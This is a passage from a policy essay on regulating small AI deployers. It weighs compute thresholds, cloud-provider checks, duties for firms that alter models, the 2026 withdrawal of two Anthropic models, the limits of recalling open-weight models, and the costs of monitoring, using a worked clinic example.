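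Egan and Heim's proposal would not cover nearly any small deployers, because it targets organisations that train the most powerful models. They suggest starting at the scale of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, and excluding the computing used to run finished models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A firm that ran one leading AI processor all year at a third of its top speed would perform about 10²² operations, one ten-thousandth of that threshold.

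In banking, where such checks cover everyone, they have been expensive, dependent on enforcement, and open to evasion. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. The rules did little for their first decade or so, because regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks then reported much more, and some customers began splitting large transactions to stay under the reporting limit. An AI developer could likewise split its work among several cloud companies, and antitrust law may restrict how much information those companies can share with each other.

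*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader role for cloud companies. The companies would secure models against theft, keep records of computing use, verify what customers told regulators and cut off customers that broke the rules. They can often tell from billing data, network traffic and power consumption whether a customer is training a large model or running one, but not which data the model used or whether its answers were any good. Special hardware may eventually let customers prove that they ran a particular safety test without revealing anything else.

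Heim and colleagues also focus on the most advanced models and exclude services that offer ready-made models, though most small firms use AI through such services. They note that cloud companies could play the same role for those services if a government wanted to regulate them. Goemans and colleagues consider watching for sudden jumps in computing use, which might reveal a large-scale search for software flaws, but they doubt that such jumps would stand out reliably from legitimate work. This monitoring would not reveal a small deployer that wrongly rejects tenants, because its computing use would look normal.

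### Firms that alter models

Further training to alter a model typically costs less than 1 percent of the original training, according to Williams and colleagues. In one study they cite, most enhancement techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. Many firms also alter models. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service that lets customers use and adapt OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year, though not all of them changed the models.

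Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance and with rules that make developers plan for modifications. If these proved insufficient, a firm that altered an already regulated model would have its own duties, but only if it had knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly or had another reason to believe that its changes created an unacceptable risk. The firm would have to register with the authorities, describe its changes and show that the risk was acceptable.

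This proposal would spare most small firms and give a regulator a rule to enforce against a firm that deliberately removed safeguards. It would miss some accidents, because a firm could make its model less safe without knowing it. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. The proposal also does not cover firms that use a model unchanged, and a criminal who removed the safeguards would be unlikely to register.

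Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a firm that alters a general-purpose model generally takes on a model developer's duties only if the changes used more than a third as much computing as the original training. Few small firms could afford that much computing for a leading model.

### Two models withdrawn in one evening

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners inside the US and on Anthropic's own staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, and it did so that night. Its other models kept running. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026),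 and access returned on July 1.

One letter to one company ended access to a model within hours for what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people, and no inspector had to find any of the deployers.

The recall was also blunt, affecting careful and careless customers alike, and Americans as well as the foreigners the government had targeted. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without having their safeguards bypassed. The company had an interest in saying so, but the government did not publish the order, so the government's case is hard to judge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds.

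A developer's ability to recall a model quickly is therefore useful only if the government has good grounds for ordering the recall. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in law. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the system the administration has since built as de facto licensing. In October the administration had still not published its framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered.

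### Why published weights can't be recalled

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the same letter would have had much less effect. Anthropic could have deleted its own copy and asked Hugging Face to take down the download page, but copies on other people's computers would have kept working, even without an internet connection. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but each deployer has to choose to install it. The developer may also be unable to withdraw the licence. The licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, is perpetual and irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms.

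A government could partly recall a dangerous open-weight model by ordering cloud companies to stop offering it, because small firms usually rent the largest of these models from them. The order would not affect the smaller models that firms run themselves. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

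US law and policy add to the difficulty. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. The White House's framework relies on voluntary cooperation from developers and does not cover open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

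### One clinic, two models

A clinic with five doctors might want AI to summarise patients' notes. It could subscribe to a small software vendor's assistant, which sends the notes to a hosted model. Or it could download an open-weight model, train it further on the clinic's old letters and run it on a computer on site.

| Duty | Hosted assistant | Altered open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests the model before release | Covers the model the clinic uses | Covers the original, not the clinic's version |
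| Developer monitors use and can withdraw the model | Yes, through the vendor's account | No |
| Cloud company checks the identity of its largest customers | No, the vendor is far too small | No, the clinic rents nothing |
| Cloud company keeps records of computing use | Records probably identify the vendor, not the clinic | No records |
| Firms that alter models register | The vendor, if it knowingly weakened the safeguards | The clinic, if the original model is regulated and the clinic knew of the risk |
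| Deployer checks the summaries | Only the clinic can do this | Only the clinic can do this |

Suppose the clinic produces 20,000 summaries a year and the hosted model leaves out an important allergy in one of every 2,000, which makes ten dangerous summaries a year. If doctors compare each summary with the full record and catch nine omissions in ten, they miss one a year instead of all ten. If the developer halved the model's error rate, doctors would miss one omission every two years with checking and five a year without it. Checking makes more difference at this clinic than the better model does, but the better model would help every clinic that uses it.

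Now suppose the old letters rarely mentioned allergies, because the clinic recorded them on a separate form. A model trained on those letters might learn to leave allergies out. If it did so once in every 500 summaries, there would be 40 dangerous summaries a year, or four with careful checking. No developer or cloud company would notice. The clinic would probably have no duty to register, because it didn't change the safeguards and didn't know it had made the model worse.

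In the EU, the clinic might also have few duties under the AI Act, because most of a deployer's duties apply only to high-risk uses and have not yet taken effect. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents also leave model providers, system providers and deployers knowing even less about one another's work.

The clinic already has a health regulator that knows its address and inspects it. Those inspections could cover rules on checking AI summaries, whichever model the clinic uses. A letting agent may have no such regulator, but a rule from the food industry could help authorities find it. EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied each product and which businesses they sold it to. If AI vendors had to keep similar records, a regulator investigating a faulty model could trace it through each vendor to the deployers, without the developer holding all their names. This would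 work for hosted tools but not for models that deployers download.

### Costs for small deployers

Monitoring means someone else holds the clinic's data. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping data for 30 days "carries real costs" with customers, and patients' notes are among the most sensitive data a small firm handles. Goemans and colleagues suggest keeping logs only when a precise filter detects a particular kind of misuse, but they question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. The billing records that Heim and colleagues prefer are much less intrusive, but they would not show missing allergies. In general, monitoring is a weaker substitute for inspection when the supplier sees less of the deployer's work.

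Monitoring also gives suppliers more power over their customers. Suppose a developer has 100,000 small business customers, of whom 100 are planning serious misuse. If its filter catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will flag 90 wrongdoers and 999 innocent firms. A developer facing heavy penalties for missed misuse might suspend all 1,089. A large bank could get a human to review its case quickly, but a two-person firm might lose its main tool for weeks. Williams and colleagues warn that strict duties could lead developers to ban modifications, which would entrench the developers' power. An independent appeals process would help, but it would need funding.

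Small firms may not get access to the models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that in June 2026, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of users. Such controls cost a small firm more per user than a large one. The incentive to turn away small customers resembles the one freight brokers now face with unrated carriers.

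Finally, strict duties on hosted models may push people towards models that nobody monitors. Suppose new checks halve the rate of harm among customers who stay with hosted models, but those who leave cause harm at three times the original rate. If a fifth of all use moves, total harm is exactly what it was before:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1

Any more movement than that leaves the public worse off. The figures are invented, but even a small shift could matter because the people most likely to move are those planning misuse. The attackers in the NCSC's November report were already using open models as well as resold access to hosted ones.

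There is less evidence about ordinary firms. Cloud companies that host both closed and open-weight models could check whether customers switched to open-weight ones during the 19 days of the June withdrawal. This test would probably understate the effect of lasting restrictions, because Anthropic's older models were still available and most customers had little reason to look beyond them.
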